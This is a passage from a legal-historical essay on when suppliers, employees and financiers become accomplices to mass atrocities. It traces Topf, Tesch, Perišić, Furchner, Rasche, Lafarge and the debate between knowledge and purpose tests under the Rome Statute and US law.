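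His brother Ernst-Wolfgang had gone west before the Soviet army took over Erfurt, and the Soviet authorities would not let him return. This probably saved him from the engineers' fate. He re-established the firm in Wiesbaden, intending to specialise in crematorium and refuse ovens. A denazification tribunal took no action against him. Hazan reports that the Wiesbaden public prosecutor investigated him as an accessory to murder but dropped the case in 1951. West German law allowed such prosecutions, as the trials of Gerhard Peters showed. But Ernst-Wolfgang, unlike Peters, admitted nothing, and the papers that could have contradicted him were mostly in eastern Europe.

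In 1957 the journalist Reimund Schnabel published two documents about Topf's dealings with the SS. Ernst-Wolfgang Topf replied that they were not authentic and that nobody at the firm had been guilty, morally or otherwise. He maintained for the rest of his life that the SS had misused "innocent ovens" in a way no one could have foreseen. That defence is hopeless for a heated and ventilated gas chamber, though it might have been arguable for the mobile ovens of 1939. His company went bankrupt in 1963, and he died in 1979 without standing trial.

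### The SS architects in Vienna

Topf's client at Auschwitz, the SS Central Construction Management, had its own designers. A jury in Vienna tried two of them in early 1972: Walter Dejaco, who had run the planning department, and Fritz Ertl, who had been the office's deputy head. The public benches were empty on the opening day. According to Allen (2007), in *Realms of Oblivion*, prosecutors had hoped for something like the Frankfurt Auschwitz trial, which had more than twenty defendants. The court reluctantly accepted three and then dismissed the charges against one, a construction foreman.

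The prosecution seemed to have strong evidence. Over sixty people testified, and according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Austrian Jury Acquits Two Ex-Nazis*, the court saw blueprints with lifts for moving bodies from the gas chambers to the ovens, all signed by Dejaco. He replied that he had signed other people's drawings without studying them. He said he had thought the ventilated rooms were mortuaries, where ventilation was not unusual. In September 1942, two days after Sander wrote his letter about the four-storey oven, Dejaco had travelled with the camp's commandant, Rudolf Höss, to inspect a method of burning bodies. Dejaco claimed he had gone only to measure a charcoal kiln.

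The jury unanimously acquitted both men of taking a direct part in the murders. It then voted five to three that Dejaco had not contributed less directly either. The majority relied partly on an expert's opinion that the plans of two early gas chambers, in converted buildings outside the crematoria, did not reveal their purpose. The jury found by five votes to three that Ertl had contributed. The jurors believed that he had known nothing about the gas chambers until the middle of 1942 but had gradually understood what was happening. They nevertheless excused him unanimously because he had acted under orders and had, in their view, done everything he could to get away.

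Ertl, who admitted that people in the camp had talked about gassings, came closer to a conviction than Dejaco, who had signed the plans but denied nearly everything. The historian Kuretsidis-Haider lists both acquittals among the scandalous verdicts of the Austrian trials.

On its own, a drawing of a ventilated cellar could show a mortuary, as Dejaco said. That explanation is less plausible when the drawing is read with a telephone note about a "gas cellar", a fitter's report of an "undressing room" and a proposal for heating. Researchers did not begin to study the technical records of the crematoria closely until the 1980s, so the Viennese jurors had less help in reading the plans than a jury would have today. But some of the evidence, such as the corpse lifts and the journey with Höss, needed little expert interpretation.

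Ertl's excuse would not have worked as well for Topf's engineers. He was an SS officer under military discipline, and the jurors thought he had tried to leave. Prüfer and Sander were civilians with ordinary employment contracts, and they offered the SS improvements it had not asked for.

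## How much help is enough, and which excuses fail

Neither the Hamburg court nor the Soviet authorities explained how large a supplier's part in a crime had to be, and the Frankfurt court asked only whether the SS had used Peters's gas. The modern test comes from the ICTY case against Anto Furundžija, who commanded a Bosnian Croat unit. In December 1998 a trial chamber convicted him of aiding and abetting the rape of a prisoner because he kept interrogating her while another man raped her.

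No treaty defined aiding and abetting, so the judges went through the post-war cases, including Tesch's. They decided that practical help, encouragement or moral support can count if it has a "substantial effect" on the crime. A prosecutor does not have to show that the crime would have failed without it. The judges also dropped the word "direct", which an earlier chamber had used, because it might suggest that the help must be tangible or must cause the crime.

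The requirement that help be "substantial" is less demanding than it sounds. Case Matrix Network, a reference service on international criminal law, explains that the tribunals wanted to exclude remote involvement. But it also quotes the trial judgment against Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb, in which the judges required only a contribution that "in fact has an effect on the commission of the crime". Neither judgment specifies how large the contribution must be. Olsen, the hypothetical wholesaler, has plainly done enough if she supplies half the gas that the commander uses to kill prisoners, but it is uncertain whether one tin in a thousand would be enough.

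The test can also cover help that comes after the killing or that the killer never uses. A lookout helps even if nobody comes, because his companions work more confidently. The Furundžija judges applied this reasoning to a British case that convicted a man for cremating the bodies of four women prisoners. Knowing that somebody would get rid of the bodies made the killing easier for the killers. The judges thought the case was out of line with others on the question of knowledge, but not on this point. The same reasoning would cover Topf's supply of crematorium ovens.

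Olsen might be guilty even if the commander leaves her tins in a shed and uses a competitor's. If he began the killing because he knew he had her gas in reserve, her delivery encouraged him. A prosecutor could have tried this argument against Peters, but would have needed evidence that the killers knew about Gerstein's supply and relied on it.

### An army that fights and murders

A dealer who sells to a murderer is a fairly simple case, but it is harder to decide what to do about someone who supplies an army that both fights a war and murders civilians.

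Momčilo Perišić became the most senior officer of the Yugoslav Army in August 1993. Under his command, the army sent soldiers and supplies to the Bosnian Serb army, whose men were killing civilians in Sarajevo and Srebrenica. A majority of the trial judges found that this aid contributed substantially to the crimes and that Perišić knew it. The court sentenced him to 27 years in prison for these and other crimes. In February 2013, the Appeals Chamber acquitted him by four votes to one.

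Perišić's acquittal on the Bosnian crimes depended on two words in the 1999 Tadić appeal judgment, which had described aiding and abetting as acts "specifically directed" to assist a particular crime. Later judgments often repeated the phrase, but none had analysed it at length. According to the ICTY's *Appeal Judgement Summary for Momčilo Perišić* (2013), they hadn't needed to because the helpers in those cases had been close to the crimes, which made the link obvious. Because Perišić was far away and his army was independent of the Bosnian Serb one, the judges required separate proof that his aid was directed at the crimes.

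The judges accepted two ways of proving that the aid was directed at the crimes. The prosecution could show that the Bosnian Serb army was an entirely criminal organisation, or that Yugoslavia had targeted its aid at the crimes. The judges found neither. The army was fighting a war, and the soldiers and supplies it received were compatible with lawful operations. The large quantity of aid was some evidence of direction, but one would expect as much if Yugoslavia simply wanted its ally to win.

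The best argument for acquitting Perišić is that convicting him would seem to make it a crime to help an ally fight a war. Most armies commit some crimes in a long war, and the governments that help them usually know about it. Judge Moloto, who had dissented at the trial, thought the conviction came close to outlawing war. Perišić's lawyers said that under the trial judges' approach, any help to the Bosnian Serb war effort counted as aiding Bosnian Serb crimes. The same reasoning could apply to an official who sent rifles to Syrian rebels while human rights groups were reporting that some of them kidnapped and executed people.

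The prosecution replied that help is directed towards a crime if it facilitates the crime, so the phrase "specific direction" adds nothing to the requirement of a substantial effect. It also argued that attacks on civilians were so central to Bosnian Serb strategy that Perišić could not have helped only the lawful part of the war. Judge Liu dissented on appeal, and IWPR's *Yugoslav Army Chief Acquitted on Appeal* reports him as saying that specific direction was not required at all. He pointed out that most earlier judgments had copied the phrase without applying it. Coco and Gal also argue in *Losing Direction* that no court had previously used the requirement in this sense.

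Liu would have upheld the convictions for Sarajevo and Srebrenica, and his argument was stronger. It is hard to see what "directed" means if it does not refer to the sender's aim. Two generals could send identical crates of shells to the same depot, one hoping they will hit soldiers and the other hoping they will hit a market. The majority insisted that specific direction was part of the act and not of the guilty mind, but accepted that the helper's state of mind could be evidence of it. In cases like this, the requirement comes close to a test of the helper's purpose.

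The majority also struggled to reconcile Tesch's conviction with their rule. In a footnote to the ICTY's *Perisic Appeal Judgement* (2013), they cited evidence that the accused had arranged for SS units to be trained to kill people with the gas. But that evidence came from Sehm, the easiest of the witnesses to attack. Without his testimony, Tesch's sales to the camp look very much like general assistance. That argument would not have helped Topf's engineers, because a proposal to heat a gas chamber is directed at killing on any reading.

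Other judges soon rejected the requirement. In September 2013 the Special Court for Sierra Leone declined to follow the Perišić ruling and upheld the conviction of Charles Taylor, the former president of Liberia, who had supplied arms to rebels in Sierra Leone. In January 2014 a differently composed ICTY Appeals Chamber also declined to follow it, in the case of Nikola Šainović and others. One defendant, the Yugoslav general Vladimir Lazarević, had argued that his acts were not specifically directed at the crimes in Kosovo. The judges dismissed his argument, with one dissent. They wrote that they "unequivocally" rejected the Perišić approach as contrary to earlier cases and to customary international law, in a passage quoted in IRMCT's *Specific direction*, an entry in the tribunals' official case-law database.

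The prosecution asked the tribunal to reconsider Perišić's case, but the acquittal stood. Another appeal ruling rejected the specific direction requirement in 2015. Opinio Juris' *Specific Direction Again* (2015) criticized the judges for spending one paragraph on the issue and giving no reason beyond the earlier rejection. That criticism is fair, but it applies less to the earlier ruling in Šainović's case, where the judges had reviewed both the tribunals' case law and customary law.

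Suppose Olsen sells shells to a general who is defending one town and shelling the market in another, and she knows about the market. Under the Perišić rule, she is probably safe unless she sends the shells to the battery firing on the market. Under the Šainović rule, she is guilty if her shells have a substantial effect on that attack. She would have a better defence if she sold the general winter boots, because boots contribute little to the shelling. But it is hard to see how she could safely keep selling shells once she knows about the market.

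### Ordinary business and the camp secretary

German courts handle similar cases under a doctrine on "neutral" professional acts, the kind a wholesaler or bank clerk would perform for any customer. The Federal Court of Justice set out the leading version in 2014 and repeated it in its judgment on a camp secretary, *Beihilfe zur systematischen Ermordung der europäischen Juden durch Verwaltungstätigkeit in einem Konzentrationslager* (2024).

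Help is always criminal if the helper knows that the recipient's conduct is aimed exclusively at a crime. The court says such help loses its "everyday character" and becomes an act of solidarity with the offender. If the recipient also does lawful things and the helper contributes only to those, she is not an accessory, because her help would make sense even without the crime.

The court has a separate rule for a helper who does not know how the recipient will use her help but thinks he might use it for a crime. She may normally trust that he will not. She loses this protection if the risk she saw was so high that she was in effect supporting someone clearly inclined to commit the crime.

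This gives business people more protection than German law gives most helpers, for whom conditional intent is enough. If Olsen sees a one-in-four chance that the commander is gassing people and fills a routine order anyway, she may well go free. Her position would be much worse if he asked for gas without its warning agent, as Peters said the SS had done, because that order would not be routine.

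The doctrine resembles specific direction but is stricter about help that serves both lawful and criminal ends. The judges acquitted Perišić because his aid could have been for the lawful war. The German court asks whether the helper helped only with the lawful part, and someone who sends a mixed-use shipment to a known murderer does not meet that standard.

The secretary was Irmgard Furchner, who started work at the Stutthof camp near Danzig in June 1943, when she was 18. She was the only stenographer in the commandant's office until April 1945. In December 2022 a regional court in Itzehoe convicted her of aiding 10,505 murders and five attempted murders and gave her a suspended two-year sentence. About 9,500 of the victims died from conditions in the camp, and the SS gassed another thousand with Zyklon B. The BGH dismissed her appeal in August 2024, when she was 99.

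According to DW's *Sekretärin für KZ-Verbrechen mitverantwortlich* (2024), the camp secretary's lawyer argued that she thought her job was normal secretarial work and did not know she was part of a machinery of murder. The trial court found that she had known. She could see part of the route to the gas chamber from the office, and the smell of burning bodies was present every day. Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) added that everything the men running the camp did during her time there was criminal, even before the mass gassings, because they kept prisoners in conditions that killed them. She might occasionally have typed an order for something harmless, but those were not the only letters she typed.

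The Federal Court of Justice's *Conviction of a Former Civilian Employee at Stutthof Concentration Camp final* (2024) describes the Stutthof judgment as continuing the court's recent case law, particularly a 2016 decision about Auschwitz. Brüning (2025) identifies the Auschwitz defendant as Oskar Gröning, an SS guard. The 2016 decision had made the larger change. In 1969 the court had refused to hold everyone who worked in the Auschwitz killing programme responsible for all of its murders, and it now accepts that this ruling helped to misdirect later prosecutions.

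Verfassungsblog's *Die Grenzen der „Neutralität“* (2024) observes that the 2024 judgment made the formula more concrete. The court applied it to a typist and held that a camp's operation can be exclusively criminal even if those in charge merely accepted some of the deaths. It left open whether any work by camp staff could count as neutral. Scholars disagree about this, and the answer could matter to outside suppliers too. A baker who delivered bread to Stutthof would be dealing with men whose whole enterprise was criminal, but his bread would keep prisoners alive. It would be strange to call that help with murder, and the court's more basic requirement that the help must further the crime should protect him.

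### Lawful goods and willing competitors

The Furundžija judges wrote that a helper's conduct may be lawful in itself and become criminal only in combination with the principal's crime. Tesch's lawyer had taken the opposite view, as he thought that a pesticide's ordinary use protected its seller.

The lawful use of the goods is still relevant as evidence, because it gives a seller a reason not to suspect her customer. Once she knows about the crime, it helps her only if she can prevent her goods from being used unlawfully. Writing "for lice only" on the invoice would not do that, but Olsen might manage it by sending her own staff to fumigate the barracks and bring back every unused tin.

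Many suppliers also say, often correctly, that somebody else would have stepped in. Topf's competitor Kori wanted the SS contracts, and Perišić claimed that he could not have stopped the flow of aid. A local official who had organised deportations of Jews on Gestapo orders in 1941 and 1942 argued that others would have taken his place if he had refused. A German court in the French occupation zone answered that a helper is just as culpable even if the criminal could easily have obtained the same help elsewhere.

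It is no defence that another supplier would have provided the same help, because otherwise two willing suppliers could each escape liability by pointing to the other. This also follows from the rule that prosecutors do not have to prove that the crime depended on the help. Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) likewise holds that help need not have caused the result, and that any help is enough, however small, if it furthered the crime.

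Some acquittals, however, seem to accept a defendant's lack of influence as an excuse. An American tribunal at Nuremberg tried members of the Einsatzgruppen, the SS's mobile killing units, and found that two of them, Ruehl and Graf, had known about the killings. But it acquitted them of complicity because they were too junior for their objections to make any difference. Drosihn's acquittal in Hamburg looks similar, since he had no say over the deliveries.

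Ruehl and Graf were accused largely of belonging to a murderous unit and failing to protest. If silence is the only alleged contribution, it matters whether anyone would have listened to a protest. The official who organised the deportations, by contrast, actively helped, and he did so whether or not the Gestapo had a substitute ready. The same reasoning applies to a supplier who ships the goods.

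### Employees

Junior staff could still be convicted, despite the outcomes for Ruehl and Graf. The same tribunal said that another defendant, Klingelhoefer, would have been guilty even if he had been only an interpreter, because he had found and handed over lists of Communist officials, knowing that the unit would execute them. Post-war courts also convicted drivers who took victims or killers to executions, but two drivers in another British case went free because they said they had not known the purpose of the trip. All these men did ordinary jobs, and the courts distinguished between them by what they knew and what their work contributed.

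Furchner's conviction fits this pattern. The court could not identify any incriminating letter that she had certainly typed. It inferred that she had handled most of the correspondence needed for the camp's killings, because there was a great deal of it and she was the office's only stenographer. It also held that her reliability had encouraged the commandant. That second ground is more troubling, since almost any diligent employee encourages an employer in some sense, but the typing alone was enough to support the conviction.

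Furchner's case does not necessarily mean that the Hamburg prosecutors should have charged Tesch's clerks. Furchner worked for the murderers, in an organisation that the court considered wholly criminal. Biagini, who filed Tesch's travel reports, worked for a pesticide firm with thousands of legitimate sales, and filing those reports would have made sense even if the SS had never killed anyone. A clerk who processed the Auschwitz orders while knowing about the gassings would have been in a position much closer to Furchner's.

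The judges in Furundžija gave a good reason for not accepting a small role as an excuse. They observed that states which practise torture tend to divide the work so that nobody carries the whole moral burden. One person orders it, another asks the questions, another provides the tools and another keeps the victim alive. If a small role were an excuse, a state could reduce the number of people a court could convict by dividing the work further.

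An employee's position can still affect the sentence. Furchner received a two-year suspended sentence for aiding more than ten thousand murders, largely because she was a teenager at the time and the court applied juvenile law.

### What duress requires

Of these excuses, only fear can clear someone who knew about the crime and contributed substantially to it. The Rome Statute requires a threat of imminent death, or of continuing or imminent serious bodily harm, to the accused or another person. The accused must act necessarily and reasonably to avoid the threat, and must not intend to cause a greater harm than the one she is trying to avoid. The prospect of losing a contract, a bonus or a career does not qualify.

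The ICTY was stricter about killing. Dražen Erdemović, a soldier who helped shoot hundreds of unarmed men after the fall of Srebrenica, said that he would have been shot himself if he had refused. In 1997 the Appeals Chamber held by three votes to two that duress could reduce his sentence but could not fully excuse a soldier who killed innocent people. Erdemović had fired the gun himself, so the ruling does not settle whether duress could excuse a frightened supplier. The Rome Statute leaves a similar uncertainty, because it allows the defence only if the accused did not intend to cause a greater harm than the one she sought to avoid. A supplier who knows that thousands will die might claim that she did not *intend* their deaths, and it is unclear whether a court would have to reject that claim.

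An order does not by itself amount to duress. The BGH upheld the finding that Furchner was not excused by the orders she received or by any compulsion behind them. She had recognised from the beginning that the orders served to carry out murders. The IG Farben judges accepted necessity more readily for directors who used forced labour, but refused it to men who had acted on their own initiative. Prüfer would have failed under either approach, since he had volunteered the idea of heating the gas chamber.

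A claim of duress also depends on when the threat was present. Suppose an SS officer puts a pistol on Olsen's desk and tells her to load a truck with gas. She has a strong claim of duress for that truck, if the court will excuse help with killing at all. If she then moves to a neutral country, out of the officer's reach, and keeps filling his orders for another year, she has almost no claim for those later orders.

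## Whether knowledge is enough or purpose is required

Few suppliers can claim duress. Most traded with murderers to make money, as they did with anybody else. A supplier who did so knowing about the murders is guilty under the knowledge test but may not be under the purpose test. The charge against Tesch and his staff alleged only knowledge, and the Hamburg court convicted two of them without explaining why that was enough. Later judges have had to supply their own reasons, and they disagree.

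### What the post-war courts required

The ICTY judges who tried Furundžija noted that the prosecutors in Hamburg had not tried to prove that Tesch and Weinbacher meant to help the SS kill. The men's purpose was to sell insecticide at a profit. They also noted that no prosecutor had proved that the drivers who took victims or killers to executions drove in order to help with the killing. The judges concluded that a helper must know that his acts assist the crime but need not share the principal's aims. He need not know exactly which crime the principal has in mind, and he is guilty if he knows that one of several crimes will probably follow and one of them does.

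The United Nations tribunal for Rwanda applied the same test to genocide but also required knowledge of the principal's specific intent. In a ruling that Case Matrix Network quotes, its appeal judges held that the helper must know that the principal intends to destroy a group, but does not have to share that intent. If Olsen, the hypothetical wholesaler, knows that the commander is gassing prisoners but believes his only aim is to make room for new ones, she can be an accessory to murder but not to genocide.

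The survey in Furundžija's case has some weak points. The judges conceded that British military courts had mostly applied domestic law, so those cases, including Tesch's, are weaker evidence of an international rule. They also found a contrary German appeal ruling, which concerned three junior government employees who had searched Jewish women for valuables before their deportation. A lower court convicted the employees, but the appeal court quashed the convictions because it thought a helper had to share the principal's state of mind. The judges discounted this ruling as inconsistent with the other cases.

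The judges in the leading case for the knowledge test did not deal fully with the Rome Statute, which governments had adopted five months earlier. They quoted its clause on helping "for the purpose of facilitating" a crime when discussing what counts as help. But when discussing the required mental state, they cited only the Statute's general article on intent and knowledge, along with a United Nations draft code that used the word "knowingly". The general article applies "unless otherwise provided", and the purpose clause looks very much like such a provision. The judges did not address this point, which is the best textual argument against the knowledge test.

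### Money for the SS

The American tribunal that convicted the steel magnate Friedrich Flick over forced labour is a better authority than the Hamburg court, because it gave reasons. Flick and his former associate Otto Steinbrinck belonged to a circle of businessmen around Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, and contributed large sums to it. The United Nations War Crimes Commission's *Law Reports of Trials of War Criminals* (1949) reproduces the tribunal's reasoning that anyone who knowingly supported a criminal organisation with his influence and money was "if not a principal, certainly an accessory" to its crimes. The prosecution had to prove what the men knew, but the judges could not believe that someone as intelligent and well informed as Steinbrinck was wholly ignorant of the character of the SS.

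The judges accepted that neither Flick nor Steinbrinck had wanted or approved of the atrocities, and said that party membership had been a sort of insurance for them. Steinbrinck had commanded a U-boat in the First World War and had risked his crew to save survivors of a ship he had sunk. The judges found it unthinkable that he would willingly take part in the slaughter of defenceless people. Under a purpose test, these findings would have pointed to an acquittal. The tribunal treated them as mitigation and sentenced Steinbrinck to five years, solely for belonging to the SS and funding it. Flick's seven-year sentence also covered forced labour and plunder.

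The tribunal was much less careful about the connection between the money and the killing. It did not link any payment to a particular crime and thought it made no difference whether the SS had spent the money "on salaries or for lethal gas". A modern court would at least ask whether the payments had a substantial effect on the murders.

### The banker's loan

Supporters of the purpose test rely on the April 1949 judgment of a different American tribunal, which tried twenty-one defendants, most of them officials of Nazi ministries. Another defendant, Karl Rasche, was a director of the Dresdner Bank, which had lent large sums to SS businesses that used concentration camp prisoners and to agencies that were moving populations around occupied Europe. The judges found that Rasche knew how the borrowers would use the money, because bankers do not lend on that scale without asking. They still acquitted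 him of the charge over these loans, but convicted him of plunder and of membership in the SS.

In the Ministries Case at Nuremberg, the judges compared a bank to a merchant who sells materials to a builder, knowing that the finished house will be used for an unlawful purpose. They thought such a transaction might deserve moral condemnation but were not prepared to call it a violation of international law.

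In 2009 a federal appeals court in New York concluded from Rasche's acquittal that knowledge was not enough. Since Rasche had known and was still acquitted, the court reasoned, the prosecution must have failed to prove purpose. A federal appeals court in California rejected that reading in *Doe I v. Cisco Systems, Inc.* (2023, opinions by Berzon and Christen), a case about surveillance technology. Judge Berzon, who wrote for the majority, thought Rasche went free because his loans did not amount to the kind of help that makes someone an accessory, not because of his state of mind.

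Her reading is better. The tribunal asked whether making such a loan was a crime, which is a question about the act, and did not ask whether Rasche had hoped that the SS would mistreat its prisoners.

The same judges convicted another banker, Emil Puhl, a vice president of the Reich Bank. According to the *Judgment* (1949) of Judge Christianson's tribunal, the SS sent the bank more than seventy deliveries of goods taken from murdered Jews, including wedding rings and gold teeth. Puhl told an employee named Thoms to keep the matter secret. The bank credited the proceeds to a fictitious "Max Heiliger", and the state mint melted down the teeth. The judges refused to exonerate a man who "knowingly took part in disposing of the loot". Since they required only knowledge from Puhl, they are unlikely to have required purpose from Rasche a few pages later.

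Puhl's case does not settle whether knowledge is enough, because the judges said that stealing from the victims was one of the aims of the extermination programme. Someone who helps dispose of the stolen goods is therefore closer to carrying out the plan than someone who lends the thief money.

Treating the loan as too remote is also hard to reconcile with Tesch's conviction. Rasche's judges compared him to a seller of goods, and if selling goods to a criminal is not help, Tesch should have been acquitted too. One possible distinction is that Tesch's firm sold the gas the SS killed with, whereas a loan can pay for anything. But so can a gift of money, and Flick's judges still convicted donors. A lender expects repayment, but that hardly seems enough to explain the difference between five years in prison and an acquittal, so the two tribunals probably just disagreed.

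### The wording of the Rome Statute

Article 25(3)(c) of the Rome Statute makes a person guilty if he helps with a crime "for the purpose of facilitating" it. The article expressly counts "providing the means for its commission" as help, so the drafters had suppliers in mind.

Scholars generally trace the phrase to the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a template for state legislatures. The code requires an accomplice to act "with the purpose of promoting or facilitating" the offence. An early draft would also have convicted someone who knowingly gave substantial help, but the institute's members removed that provision after a debate in which Judge Learned Hand opposed it. In a 1938 counterfeiting case, Hand had written that an accomplice to a crime must "seek by his action to make it succeed", a test that a merchant indifferent to what his customer does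 would not meet.

This history favours a strict reading, but it is far from certain that the governments negotiating in Rome meant to adopt an American argument when they adopted American wording. David Scheffer, who led the United States delegation, wrote with Caroline Kaeb that the clause was a compromise between the specific intent requirement that some countries wanted and the existing knowledge test. Scheffer later filed a brief supporting the plaintiffs in the Cisco case, so he is not neutral, but he has first-hand knowledge of the negotiations.

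The Statute's purpose requirement has at least three plausible meanings. The strictest requires the helper to aim at the crime. Scheffer reads "purpose" in line with the Statute's general definition of intent, which is satisfied if a person knows that a result will occur in the ordinary course of events. Judge Berzon observed that this is almost the same as the knowledge test. The main objection to Scheffer's reading is that the general definition would apply anyway, so the purpose requirement would add nothing.

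The law professor James Stewart proposed a third reading in *An Important New Orthodoxy on Complicity in the ICC Statute?* (2015). He argued that "purpose" applies only to the act of helping, and that the helper's state of mind about the result need only be the one the crime itself requires. So Olsen is guilty if she deliberately supplies the commander with gas while knowing that people will die, but not if she carelessly leaves her warehouse unlocked and he takes the gas. Stewart relied on another clause of the Model Penal Code, under which an accomplice in conduct that causes a result needs only the culpability towards that result that the offence requires.

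That clause may not cover a merchant. It fits a passenger who urges a driver to race through a town, where the car kills a pedestrian. The passenger wanted the driver to race, though he did not want anyone to die. Olsen does not want the commander to gas anybody, so even his conduct is not her purpose. If the Statute follows the code this closely, she may still go free.

The International Criminal Court has adopted a position between the strict reading and Stewart's. In October 2016 a trial chamber convicted the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba and four associates over the bribing of witnesses in his earlier trial. One of them, Fidèle Babala, had helped by transferring money. The judges held that an accessory must aim to facilitate the offence, and not merely know that his conduct will help. Under their test he need not aim for the offence itself to occur, as long as he knows that it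 will occur in the ordinary course of events.

This test was easy to apply to Babala, because a secret payment to a witness has hardly any other purpose. It is much harder to apply to a wholesaler. A judge could say that Olsen aimed to supply the means of murder, and so to facilitate it, or that she aimed only to fill an order. The court has not yet convicted a commercial supplier, so it has not had to choose between these readings.

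### Helping a group

Prosecutors can also use Article 25(3)(d) of the Statute, which applies to someone who contributes "in any other way" to a crime by a group acting with a common purpose. The contribution must be intentional, and the helper must either aim to further the group's criminal activity or purpose or know that the group intends to commit the crime. A helper who has that knowledge does not also need to have that aim.

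The judges in Furundžija's case thought this clause covered participants in a joint criminal enterprise rather than accessories. The International Criminal Court has applied it more widely. In March 2014 it convicted Germain Katanga, a militia leader in eastern Congo, as an accessory to the massacre of villagers at Bogoro, partly because he had arranged for weapons to reach the attackers. The majority required proof that he had made a significant contribution and had known that the group intended to commit each particular crime. They acquitted him of rape and sexual slavery because the prosecution had not proved that these crimes were part of the common purpose. In June 2024 the court relied on the same clause for some of its convictions of Al Hassan, a member of the Islamic police in Timbuktu.

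The clause therefore seriously threatens suppliers, since groups commit nearly all mass killings. Case Matrix Network lists conversations with the killers about their plans among the evidence that can prove knowledge of a group's intention. Peters's talk with the SS officer Gerstein would be a good example.

Both sides can use this clause to interpret the one before it. Supporters of the purpose test can argue that the drafters chose the word "knowledge" here, so "purpose" in the earlier clause must mean something different. Their opponents can reply that it would be strange to acquit Olsen of helping one murderer but convict her of helping two who had agreed on a plan. The first argument fits the text better, but it helps Olsen only if the commander acts alone, which is unlikely in a camp.

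The court has tried to limit who can be liable under this route. In 2011 it declined to send to trial Callixte Mbarushimana, a rebel official living in Paris whom prosecutors accused of helping a militia through its press campaign. The judges warned that without a minimum level of contribution, every grocer, landlord or taxpayer who dealt with a criminal group could be liable. They therefore raised the amount of help required, without raising the required level of knowledge or intent.

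### The American split

American courts have argued about purpose mainly in civil cases. The Alien Tort Statute of 1789 lets foreigners sue in federal court over violations of international law. Although a defendant can lose only money, most judges have applied the tests of international criminal law rather than ordinary American rules on civil liability.

In *Khulumani* (2007), victims of apartheid sued companies that had done business in South Africa. The New York appeals court allowed the claims to go forward, but its judges disagreed on the test for liability. Judge Robert Katzmann wanted a standard that nobody disputed, so he required that a helper act with the purpose of facilitating the crime. He found no source of international law that would excuse such a helper, but the authorities were divided about one who merely knew. Judge Hall would have applied American tort law, under which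 knowledge is enough.

Two years later, the same court made Katzmann's view binding in its circuit in a case against Talisman Energy, a Canadian oil company working in Sudan. Talisman had helped build roads and improve airstrips near the oil fields, and its business produced revenue for the government. The court accepted that the Sudanese government had attacked civilians, that the attacks had helped the oil business and that oil money had strengthened the army. It ruled for Talisman because the plaintiffs had no evidence that the company had acted with the purpose of supporting the attacks. The judges also feared that a knowledge test would let private plaintiffs use lawsuits to impose what amounted to an embargo. A third appeals court, which covers Maryland and Virginia, adopted the purpose test in 2011 in a case about chemicals sold to Iraq.

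The appeals court in Washington disagreed the same year. Villagers from Aceh in Indonesia had sued Exxon, alleging that soldiers guarding its natural gas plant had killed and tortured people. The court held that knowledge was enough because the Rome Statute was a treaty governing one court, not a summary of international custom. It later vacated the decision, which is therefore no longer binding.

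Judge Berzon adopted the same reasoning in the Cisco case and took it further. Article 10 of the Rome Statute says that nothing in that part of the treaty limits existing or developing international law for other purposes. She cited scholars who explain that the drafters added this safeguard because some of the treaty's definitions were compromises, narrower than customary law. The "purpose" standard is also imprecise, because the Statute does not define it. The law professor Chimène Keitner has pointed out that it could mean the helper's only purpose, his main one, or one that a court infers from his knowledge of the likely consequences. Meanwhile, international courts had applied the knowledge test in dozens of cases.

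Berzon has the better argument about international law, though she is careless about some of the history. She wrongly says the British court that convicted Tesch sat in Nuremberg, and she attributes an American tribunal's judgment to the International Military Tribunal. Katzmann's method makes sense for a judge who is reluctant to let federal courts create new kinds of lawsuit, but that reason for caution applies to civil cases and doesn't show that a criminal court must find purpose.

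She also defines knowledge loosely. By her definition, a company has it if it is aware of a "substantial likelihood" that its acts will assist a crime, and a court may sometimes infer this awareness from widespread press reports. Lawyers in Charles Taylor's appeal, *Prosecutor v. Taylor*, defended a similar standard and quoted the appeal judges of a tribunal for Lebanon, who gave the example of handing a gun to a "well-known thug" who is reasonably likely to use it. This standard is close to conditional intent or recklessness, and it requires much less than Peters knew after talking to Gerstein. Part of the resistance to the knowledge test is resistance to this weaker version.

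The United States Supreme Court later took up the Cisco case. In *Brief for Respondents*, Hoffman, Sweetser and colleagues, writing for the plaintiffs, present the questions before the Court as whether two American statutes allow claims against accomplices at all, not whether such claims require knowledge or purpose. The lawyers were still careful to allege both mental states, accusing Cisco at the start of the brief of having "purposefully facilitated" persecution and, in the next sentence, of having "knowingly facilitated" torture.

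### The French ruling of 2021

France's highest criminal court ruled on 7 September 2021 that knowledge is enough for complicity in crimes against humanity. The cement company Lafarge had kept a factory open in northern Syria during the civil war, and investigators suspected that its subsidiary had paid millions of dollars to armed groups, including Islamic State. A Paris appeal court had dismissed the preliminary charge of complicity, reasoning that the payments were meant to keep the factory running.

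The high court reversed that decision. It held that an accomplice to a crime against humanity need not belong to the organisation that commits it, share its plan or approve of the killings. He must know that the principals are committing or are about to commit such a crime, and his help must make it easier to prepare or commit. Knowingly paying several million dollars to an organisation whose aims were exclusively criminal was enough. The wish to continue doing business was only a motive, which French law distinguishes from intention.

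In 1997 the court had similarly held that an accomplice did not need to share the ideology behind the crime. That case concerned Maurice Papon, a wartime official in Bordeaux who had helped organise deportations of Jews. In 2021 the court also reasoned that if accomplices had to support the plan, many of them would go unpunished, even though their combined acts make crimes against humanity possible.

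The court decided only that the evidence could support a preliminary charge of complicity against Lafarge, not that the company was guilty. The case also concerned payments to an organisation that the court regarded as purely criminal, which resembles the German rule about a recipient whose conduct is aimed exclusively at a crime. The ruling therefore does not settle how the court would treat a company that pays taxes to an ordinary government while knowing that the government's police torture people.

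### Which test is better

The strongest reason for requiring purpose is that everybody in a violent country knows about the crimes. The newspapers report the torture while the power company still supplies the police station and a farmer still sells vegetables to the barracks. A relief agency may have to pay a militia at a checkpoint to get food to a besieged town. Under a loose knowledge test, all of them meet one element of a terrible crime, and their safety depends on whether a judge later considers their help "substantial". Under a purpose test, they know in advance that they are safe as long as they do not want the crimes committed. The test also reflects a moral difference, since someone who would be glad if the killing stopped is usually less wicked than someone who would be disappointed.

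But the purpose test also protects the wrong people. A state planning a mass murder needs chemicals, trucks and accountants, and most of the people who provide them will not care about its cause. The law also has the best chance of deterring these people. A fanatic may accept the risk of prison, but a dealer who makes a few thousand marks from an account will probably close it if he might hang for keeping it open. Degesch earned very little from its sales to Auschwitz and Majdanek. If the law could not punish someone for continuing those sales with full knowledge of their use, it could punish almost no suppliers.

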